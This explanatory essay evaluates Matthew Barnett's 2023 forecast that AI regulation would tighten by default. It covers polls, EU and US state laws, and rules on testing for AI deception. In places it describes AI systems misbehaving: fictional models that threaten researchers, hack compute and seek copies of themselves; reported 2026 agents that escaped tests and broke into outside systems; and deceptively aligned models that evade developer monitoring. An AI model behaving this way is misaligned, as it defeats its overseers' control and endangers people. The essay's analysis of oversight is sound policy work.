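# Matthew Barnett's prediction of a strong social response to AI risk

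## What Barnett predicted, and the assumption he rejected

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) predicted that governments would regulate AI without any special push and tighten the rules as systems became more capable. He rejected an assumption long held by many of the people most worried about AI, that governments and the public would largely fail to notice the danger or do anything useful about it. He concluded that people concerned about AI risk should try to make the regulation good, since it was coming anyway.

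Barnett was a researcher associated with Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. He posted the essay on 1 November 2023 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The British government opened an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park the same day. Since March, thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models, leading AI scientists had signed a statement naming AI as an extinction risk, the US Senate had held hearings on AI, and President Biden had issued an executive order on it.

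Barnett took these events as evidence against a premise he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. In many stories of AI catastrophe, he wrote, society either fails to notice the danger until too late or does little about it, unless the AI risk community acts dramatically. This community consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners, many of them linked to LessWrong or the effective altruism movement, who worked on catastrophic AI risk before most people had heard of it. People who tell such stories seldom defend the premise and often do not state it. Yet in 2023 politicians and scientists reacted strongly to a technology that, as Barnett pointed out, was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy.

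Some of his readers had already noticed that they had been too pessimistic about policy. Barnett quoted Aaron Bergman, who guessed that someone in 2018 would have given about a 1% chance to federal action at least as good as Biden's order, relative to the state of AI. Two others agreed that policy had gone much better than they expected. Stefan Schubert, who had been writing about this kind of pessimism since 2016, replied that if people saw a 99th-percentile outcome, their models had probably been seriously wrong. His inference is reasonable, but it is based on a single order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

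### Hobbhahn's forgotten disasters

Barnett took his main example of the assumption from Marius Hobbhahn's piece of speculative fiction, *The next decades might be wild* (2022), which imagines the world up to 2050 and beyond if AI able to transform the economy becomes feasible around 2036. Hobbhahn had low confidence in the details and meant the piece as an exercise in thinking through consequences step by step.

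The incidents Barnett cited are all set in the 2030s. In one, hackers steal a pharmaceutical company's AI model and make it public, and someone uses it to create a pathogen, which they release at Dubai airport. The pathogen kills about a thousand people, then dies out because it kills its hosts faster than it can spread. A slightly different one might have killed two billion. Legislators pass no major law, and within a week news coverage has shifted to other stories. In another incident, a personal assistant model starts messaging isolated people who live near its data centre, apparently to found a cult that would break in and copy it. In a third, a medical model told to lengthen human life grows impatient with the pace of human scientists. It threatens them, hacks a large cluster of GPUs (the chips that run AI models) and looks online for volunteers for its experiments. Its operators have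 to destroy the building to turn it off.

Many more incidents of this size follow, and nobody can explain most of them. Hobbhahn writes that people are concerned but forget each incident as quickly as they once forgot oil spills and cryptocurrency frauds. Even incidents that cause billions in damage hold their attention for only a few days.

Schubert found this implausible. In a comment that Barnett quoted, he argued that people understand oil spills, and that a spill, however angry it makes them, does not normally lead them to expect many more. Harm from AI would come from a technology that is new, poorly understood and becoming more powerful every year, so a person who hears that a model has hacked a computer cluster has good reason to wonder what next year's model will do.

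This is a strong reply to the line about oil spills, but it doesn't refute the whole scenario. Barnett left out a passage in which Hobbhahn imagines the public of the 2030s demanding regulation, much as people demanded regulation of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments respond with laws that improve their ratings and achieve almost nothing. Hobbhahn gives three reasons: AI is hard to define in law, regulators have close ties to the companies, and nobody wants to shut down an industry that brings in so much tax. The public in this scenario is much more attentive than Barnett's summary suggests, but its concern doesn't lead to effective law. Schubert's point about alarm doesn't apply to that step, and the events of 2023 provide little evidence about it, since most of them were letters, statements, hearings and meetings.

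### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert had named the general error "sleepwalk bias" in 2016, defining it as the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. His examples included Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing effective to prevent revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse and exhausted resources, and the Y2K computer bug. He thought most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

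He proposed two causes. First, forecasters extend existing trends because that is easier than working out how millions of people will react to them. Second, people blur predictions with warnings. "This will happen unless we act" becomes "this will happen", partly because everyone knows that somebody will act, so a warning about what follows if nobody does has little force. A forecaster who wants to prevent a disaster therefore has a motive to predict it outright. Such statements are too gloomy as plain forecasts, and they will turn out false if they frighten people into acting.

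Schubert said the bias was only one consideration and that stronger ones might point the other way, so people could on balance be too optimistic about existential risk. He added that those who study such risks might already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also warned against working less on the risks because of the bias, since optimistic predictions, like pessimistic ones, can be self-defeating.

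His commenters offered counterexamples. One cited climate change, which is causing damage despite early warnings. Another passed on a list that included the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and the genocide of Native Americans. A third questioned the favourable cases, arguing that the Cold War hardly counts as a disaster foreseen and avoided, because it ended without a nuclear exchange only after several near misses and through a Soviet collapse that surprised nearly everyone. One commenter pointed out that trading examples can't show whether sleepwalk bias exists. That would require a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes, which is hard to collect. Schubert's thesis and the opposing view each rest on a plausible mechanism and a handful of cases.

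In a later addition to the post, Schubert listed conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely. Some concerned whether people see the disaster in time, and others whether they can act once they have seen it. He suspected that forecasters distinguish too little between cases, and so predict about the same amount of sleepwalking everywhere. A forecast about AI should therefore depend less on a general tendency than on whether people will see this particular danger in time.

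### Yudkowsky's case that nobody will see it coming

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued for years that people would not respond strongly to AI risk, and Barnett treated him as the chief source of that assumption. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the view, the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can match people across the full range of mental work.

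The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

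Yudkowsky argued that there will be signs of AGI approaching but never a clear alarm. He thought experts misjudge even their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Leading AI researchers had said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it and their own work no longer felt difficult. Yudkowsky thought those conditions would hold only when somebody had more or less built it, and that until then every sign would be open to dispute. He also didn't expect institutions to improve under pressure. Under what he called the law of continued failure, an authority that has got something badly wrong will probably get it wrong again after the next shock, because one competent enough to learn from the shock would have avoided the first mistake.

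Taken literally, this argument is compatible with Barnett's prediction. Yudkowsky was writing about agreement that AGI is imminent, and a legislature can regulate a technology while its members disagree about when the worst will come. Governments were beginning to do so in 2023. However, the extinction statement alone makes it hard to defend Yudkowsky's prediction, in a 2013 essay, that as AI advanced the public would be unable to tell one breakthrough from another and the same tiny group would be worried as before. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected at the time that people generally see a technology's big economic effects coming at least a few years ahead. When Yudkowsky brought up the atomic bomb, Christiano answered that people who knew the field had seen that it was possible, and that wartime secrecy was a special case.

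Barnett traced all this to an assumption about how AGI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement". According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he described a small team that finds some deep insights, works on them out of sight and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, after which its intelligence explodes. In that scenario, nobody regulates AI because outsiders see nothing until the end. Barnett thought the scenario, "at least as it was literally portrayed", was now very unlikely.

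Several commenters on LessWrong thought Barnett had misread the remark. One argued that the debate was about whether a box with the right algorithms could become superhuman quickly, and that Yudkowsky had expressly set aside the question of who would build it and how much competition they would face. Another thought takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, would most likely take months, with weeks the next most likely and years third, and considered this a mild win for Yudkowsky. A third defended Barnett and could not understand that verdict when investors were valuing single AI companies at around $100 billion. The second commenter then conceded that he had overlooked the word "literally", and that Yudkowsky was wrong if he had predicted that hobbyists would build AGI with no effect on the world beforehand.

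The transcripts partly support both sides. In the fuller one, the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, the main disagreement is over what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly content, a vast store of knowledge and routines that a newcomer in a basement could not rebuild alone, while Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture and that one or two of the right insights might be enough. So the first commenter was right about the subject of the debate. But Yudkowsky also said that he expected the decisive change to come from somebody's first working prototype rather than from gradual improvements in a large existing industry, which is close to what Barnett attributed to him. Barnett goes further than the remark supports when he infers that AI would have no large visible effects beforehand. In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky gave that possibility substantial weight and said that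 nobody could predict the details.

Barnett's prediction depends more on the speed of takeoff than on whether AI is developed in secret. As another commenter pointed out, AI could spend years in public view, under heavy regulation, and still advance faster than regulators could respond once it could improve itself without human help.

### Four separate claims

Barnett's post reads as one argument, but it contains four claims, and some of them could prove true while others prove false:

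1. Regulation will grow stricter and wider in scope as AI becomes more capable, along with public fear of losing control of it.
2. The rules will be mostly sensible, even on problems as hard as deception by the models themselves.
3. All this will happen by default, that is, without further effort from the people and organisations already campaigning or working on AI risk.
4. Effort should therefore go into the quality of regulation and not into broad public advocacy.

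Barnett predicted that rules would get stricter as AI advanced. When a commenter objected that the policies of 2023 were thin, he replied that they came from a time when AI still had a tiny impact, and that he was predicting how well society would respond at each point given the capabilities and evidence at that point. This makes the claim more interesting but also harder to refute, since a defender can always attribute weak rules to AI that is not yet powerful enough. Still, if capabilities rise a long way and stringency (how much a rule obliges developers to do, and what happens if they don't) does not, that would count against the prediction. Barnett asked people to judge him on the stringency, quality and scope of regulation, and showed less interest in opinion polls.

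Barnett's boldest prediction was that governments would adopt roughly the rules that mainstream safety researchers from the LessWrong world would write if they were in charge. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Later in the same post, however, he worried that legislators would rush into badly designed rules, as he thought they had with digital copyright in 1998. He seems to have meant that governments would deal with the most salient dangers and do needless damage elsewhere, which would make the two views consistent.

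"By default" is a claim about what would happen without the campaigners, which nobody can observe. Strict and sensible rules could arrive when Barnett predicted and still exist only because of the people he was advising to change course. His advice depends heavily on whether the rules would have come anyway. On the EA Forum he restated the advice in two parts: making sure that regulation is well targeted and rests on good evidence, and making sure that policymakers can adjust its strictness as they learn more about what models can do and how hard they are to align with human intentions.

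Barnett did not say that the policies of 2023 were enough, and he denied being very optimistic about how AI policy would go. He allowed that the world might act aggressively and still barely change the chance of extinction, either because the rules were poorly designed or because the technical problem was too hard for any normal amount of regulation, though he saw no strong evidence that it was that hard. He also thought that, by default, society might well fail to solve the problem of AI systems' values drifting over the long term, which he believed hardly anyone was seriously addressing.

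## Has regulation grown stricter as AI has grown more capable?

AI regulation was stricter in December 2026 than when Barnett posted his essay in November 2023, mainly because of the European Union and two American states. The US federal government, whose executive order he had treated as a clear sign of what was coming, loosened its policy in 2025 and had only partly tightened it again by the end of 2026. Over the same three years, AI models went from answering questions to working as agents, which carry out hours-long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

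Barnett expected rules to tighten alongside "popular, growing fears about losing control of the technology". Public fear and binding law should be assessed separately because they have changed at different times.

### What the public fears

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Labow (2026) presents the results for the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

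Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released the same month, asked about extinction more directly: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The combined figure of 73% slightly overstates concern, since "could potentially" is easy to agree with and "somewhat" can mean only mild concern. Respondents were firmer about policy, with 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% against.

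Question wording affects all such results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and excluded polls of volunteers. Many people chose a middle answer when a survey offered one, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

It is less clear that public concern is growing. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. It was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, then 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. Nearly all the increase came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular. Barnett was writing just after that increase, and by this measure concern has not grown in the three years since, even though AI has become much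 more capable.

But Pew's question is about daily life, and someone could come to fear a loss of control without changing their answer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is closer to what Barnett had in mind. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov polls volunteers, the method Roser avoided, so the change is more informative than the percentages themselves. It suggests that fear has grown on one side of American politics. This supports Barnett's claim less than a general increase would, because a divided public puts less pressure on whoever is in power.

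Most people say they worry about losing control of AI when pollsters ask about it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. But when Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents.

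Local politics is mostly about issues other than AI risk. In March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). A later poll put opposition at 72%. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity bills as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

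These complaints can produce strict rules that have little to do with the danger Barnett wrote about. A town that blocks a data centre may slow AI development slightly, but that doesn't make a model easier to control.

AI also matters less to voters than these percentages might suggest. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that voters' top priorities in October were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI. A commenter on Barnett's post gave a 75% chance that fewer than 10% of Americans would call AI the country's most important problem in January 2028. The natural test is Gallup's (2026) open-ended question, since respondents have to name AI unprompted. The pre-election rankings support the forecast,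 though they don't show what share of people would name AI first. Barnett could accept the forecast, since legislatures regulate many things that few voters rank first.

Policymakers may be less worried than the public. The essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. This is a guess, but the essay also reports that one of the 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI mentioned "takeover" and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk.

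### The record of laws and orders

Five days after Barnett posted, Harrison Durland asked in an EA Forum comment for case studies or base rates showing how often a burst of political talk leads to real action. Durland feared that action on AI would be "delayed, watered down, and/or diverted to less-existential risks", and that governments would then move on to the next crisis. Durland agreed, however, that the previous few weeks should change the minds of people who had expected governments to do nothing useful.

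The main steps since then are these:

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs his executive order on AI | Partly binding, later reversed |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force, with duties starting in stages | Binding |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Never became law |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Reversal |
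| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI rules | Failed attempt to override states |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Binding |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Binding from January 2026 |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws | Attempt to override states |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 |
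| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs a new order on AI; a testing framework follows in August | Framework voluntary |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | Binding |
| December 2026 | Three major proposals on frontier AI are before Congress | Pending |

The two state bills are good examples of regulation being watered down. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which is mostly about transparency and leaves out the auditor and shutdown requirements. Large developers must publish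 a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the top fine to $3 million.

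Durland was therefore right about dilution, but neither state had a law on frontier models in 2023, so even weak binding rules made regulation stricter. In California, developers that had published safety plans voluntarily were now legally required to do so.

The EU went furthest. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers that ignored these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

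Europe has had delays as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But the duties on the most capable models, which matter most for Barnett's prediction, kept their original dates.

### The loosening of 2025

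The clearest evidence against Barnett's first claim is that U.S. federal policy became less strict in 2025, while developers released models that could reason through hard problems at length and agents that could write software on their own.

Biden's order had required developers to notify the government when they trained models using more than a very high threshold of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The House of Representatives then passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened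 to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so blocking those laws depended on judges or Congress.

US federal rules on AI loosened in 2025 while models became more capable, so Barnett's usual defence, that rules are weak because AI is still weak, doesn't work for that year. A defender could fairly reply that one change of president is a poor test of a forecast that runs to 2035, and that the EU and US states were tightening their rules in the same year. But most leading developers are American, and only the federal government can set rules for all of them across the country.

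Another of Barnett's readers, SammyDMartin, argued in 2023 that governments had looked incapable only because decision-makers did not yet understand evidence that seemed obvious to specialists, and that they would act once they understood it, though not necessarily well. By 2025 the warnings were widely known in Washington, but the administration gave priority to American leadership in AI and competition with China.

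The loosening came while public concern was easing. Pew's figure slipped from 51% to 50% in 2025. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes two years of improving attitudes that ended in 2026, when the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%. The federal government became interested in testing models again that same year. This fits Barnett's idea that fear and regulation move together, but one dip and one recovery are too little evidence to establish it.

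The federal government's return to AI oversight was modest. Trump signed a new order on AI on 2 June 2026, and officials finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August. They had still not published it in September, according to a CBS report. Biden's order had formally required more of developers.

### When agents got out of their tests

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into outside systems. Hobbhahn's 2022 story had imagined similar incidents that people each time forgot within days.

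People did not forget these so quickly. Ortutay and Sanders reported that in September company leaders called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. Its inquiry had begun in the summer, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

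So Schubert was right, contrary to Hobbhahn, that people would treat such an incident differently from an oil spill. Regulators were still pursuing the matter months later. But public opinion barely changed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after a round of warnings about rogue agents, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure in September. The comparison is rough because the two organisations offered respondents slightly different answers, but there is no sign of a surge.

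The official reaction also relied on powers that governments already had. The FTC was using its general authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, which was not designed for AI agents that escape from tests. The EU has a law written for advanced models, but it may not cover these incidents. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption exempts the testing of unreleased models. If they are right, the strictest law on frontier AI has a gap at the stage where these incidents began. The Commission's handling of the two cases will therefore be a better measure of how strict European regulation is than the maximum fine.

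Congress had three major AI proposals before it in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, which covers AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would grant this power but set no binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

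Even without binding standards, a power to block models would go further than the reporting duties in Biden's order. The proposals are therefore some evidence for Barnett, because they show that members of Congress want more control over AI than the government had in 2023. But Durland worried about this stage, when there are many proposals and nothing has passed. Three years after the hearings and executive order that impressed Barnett, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Even if it passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

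## Will the rules deal with AI deception?

Barnett's second claim was that AI rules would be mostly sensible, even on deception by AI models. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models before 2035, or 75–94% if AI able to transform the economy arrives by then. So far, the laws in California and New York require developers to report some kinds of deception, but not to test for it.

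### Habryka's challenge

Barnett chose to discuss deception because of a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He had asked which policies Habryka still did not expect governments to adopt, and Habryka named "any kind of eval system that's robust to deceptive alignment". An eval is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Deceptive alignment is when a model behaves well in training and testing while pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Such a model would pass an ordinary test because it would give the same answers as a safe model during testing. Barnett thought many people in the AI risk community shared Habryka's expectation, so deception was a good test of his optimism.

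He gave examples of requirements that would count as sensible:

- testing the model rigorously in a simulation;
- altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then questioning it in many different circumstances (Barnett compared this to getting the model drunk);
- asking a separate "lie detector" model to judge its answers;
- looking for hidden motives with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network works internally;
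- making many slightly different copies of the model, in the hope that one is honest and exposes the others.

Barnett forecast only reasonable precautions and did not claim that any of these methods was foolproof. He was unsure whether Habryka wanted tests that catch all deception, however minor, or a set that catches the most dangerous forms most of the time. Both men could be right. Congress could take advice about deception and require every test on the list, and a capable enough deceptive model could still pass them all. One LessWrong commenter who held almost this combination of views bet that Barnett's forecast would come true, but thought deceptive alignment would probably remain mostly unsolved in 2035.

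Barnett also wrote a question on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, to make his conditions more specific. The question is whether the US will adopt AI regulations "that include mechanisms for uncovering AI deception" before 2035. In February 2026, the list of related questions on Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* showed a price implying an 82% chance, which is well inside Barnett's range.

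That price is weak support for him, because forecasters elsewhere think such rules are much less likely. Manifold's list also gave an 82% chance that the US would bring in testing and evaluation requirements for frontier models by 2028. On a similar question, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave only a 35% chance of mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 45% chance that before 2035 the US would require accredited bodies to check some AI systems for global catastrophic risks. That requirement is stricter than the one Barnett forecast because accredited bodies would have to do the evaluating, but looser because they wouldn't have to look for deception. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the Manifold price alone makes forecasters seem to agree with Barnett more than they do.

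### Do governments listen to experts in time?

Barnett expected good rules on deception partly because people think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. Within a week, SammyDMartin gave supporting evidence in a comment on Barnett's post. Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to build tests for abilities that might lead to loss of control, including deceiving human operators. It planned these tests before anyone had found a real instance of deceptive alignment, and it intended to work with Apollo Research, an organisation that takes such failures very seriously. SammyDMartin concluded that events had already refuted the idea that policymakers wouldn't worry about deception, and had nearly refuted the idea that superficial tests would reassure them.

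The first conclusion was fair, but the second was premature. The institute had only announced its plans, and building a test does not by itself require any company to pass it.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had argued the opposite a year earlier in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Soares thought such a ban should have been much easier than restricting AI, because the research had only a few scientists behind it and no major industry. Since governments had failed to agree even on that, he saw little reason to expect a frightening AI incident to produce good policy.

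His comparison is a stronger argument against hopes for an international agreement than against Barnett's forecast, which requires only that one country make its developers run some tests. The United States has also acted on gain-of-function research since he wrote. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the dangerous kinds. The order came five years after the pandemic began and was well short of a ban, so governments can respond to a warning but do so late and only in part.

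Another commenter thought lobbying would outweigh expert advice. The commenter argued that tobacco and asbestos companies held off serious regulation for decades, even though the dangers were easy to understand. Deception in AI models is far more technical, which gives companies more room to dispute what a test should measure.

There is also some evidence that governments in 2023 took AI seriously but thought mainly about the systems that already existed. One reader passed on a remark from the Bletchley summit that agents were hardly discussed there, perhaps because they were still mediocre and so their effects were hard to imagine. Less than three years later, regulators on both sides of the Atlantic were asking questions about agents that had got out of their tests.

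### Is there enough time to study the failures?

Barnett also expected AI capabilities to rise continuously and noticeably over years, which would give researchers time to learn the risks of individual models and demonstrate how they fail. Some of this work uses "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem and see which tests catch it. If deception proved very hard to catch, Barnett thought, the evidence would build up and regulators would adjust their policies.

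AI progress may be too quick for this process even without a fast takeoff, which is the usual reason given for thinking regulators would be left behind. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

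At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows roughly tenfold each year. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, by which time the time horizon would have doubled five times, to 32 times its starting length. The trend may not last that long, and skill at software tasks is only one part of what makes a model dangerous. Still, the rules would first apply to models very different from the ones legislators had in mind when writing them.

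METR's figures therefore support half of Barnett's argument, since progress has been continuous and visible to anyone who follows the published measurements. But he was too quick to infer that visible progress leaves enough time. One commenter doubted that model organisms would reproduce all the relevant kinds of deception early enough for governments to write the right policies, and the current pace makes that doubt more justified than it was in 2023.

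### Does caring about the problem produce a test?

Barnett's remaining reason was that people naturally care about AI not killing everyone. Polls support this, at least when pollsters raise the subject. But even if people want protection from deceptive models, that doesn't mean anyone has a working test for deception.

The commenter who doubted the value of model organisms made this point in the most detail. The commenter thought governments might well adopt policies inspired by deception and still miss the most dangerous cases, because the tools to catch them did not exist. Without much more progress in interpretability, catching even the easy cases would take onerous tests. People also use the word "deception" for several different things, each of which may need its own test, so a useful rule would have to specify what it was meant to prevent. Biden's executive order had pleasantly surprised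 the commenter, who nevertheless thought it much easier for a government to get the general direction right than details like these.

Reliably detecting deception is still an unsolved problem. This affects other safety tests too, because evaluations can't be trusted to show how a model is really disposed to behave if it may be deceiving its evaluators, as *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues. The article also argues that methods that only observe a model's behavior have structural limits, and that methods that use its internal representations are more promising. Some of the examples on Barnett's list require access to a model's internals. A sensible law would therefore have to settle who gets to look inside a company's model and what they should look for.

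Barnett could reply that regulators have eight more years to learn under his forecast. That is reasonable if somebody collects the evidence and has the power to act on it.

### What American law requires

California's SB 53 deals with deception mainly through incident reports. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines a "critical safety incident" to include a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading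 the control of its developer or user.

The exemption for evaluations is defensible, because developers might stop trying to provoke deception in tests if they had to report every case. However, tests like the ones Barnett listed are the most likely way to find a deceptive model, and the reporting duty mostly covers incidents that developers find in other ways. The duty also starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that searches less will have less to report.

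SB 53's rules on safety frameworks come closer to requiring testing. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The law prescribes no particular test, so a developer could comply by testing thoroughly for deception or by doing much less.

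Regulators may also struggle to find out which of these a company has done. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law includes no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The group, which campaigns for stronger rules, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

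New York's RAISE Act treats deception in nearly the same way as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same definition of a deceptive model, with both of California's conditions. The amending bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. It also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the risk of a model circumventing oversight. New York's version is somewhat stricter, but a developer could comply without ever running a lie detector or examining its model's internals.

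A state law could satisfy Barnett's forecast, which says "adopted in the United States". From 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed and recommend any changes to the state's AI act. If cases of deception accumulate, the office could recommend mandatory tests. This is close to the process Barnett had in mind, though legislators would still have to agree.

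All three proposals before Congress would set up evaluations, according to Transformer, but the evaluations would satisfy the forecast only if they had to include tests for deception.

The MONITOR Act is the most direct way to require deception tests, because a company that needed approval before releasing a model could hardly refuse a test that the regulator insisted on. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would make it easier to give them the access that the more ambitious methods need. Under either act, a regulator could later write rules that fulfil Barnett's prediction.

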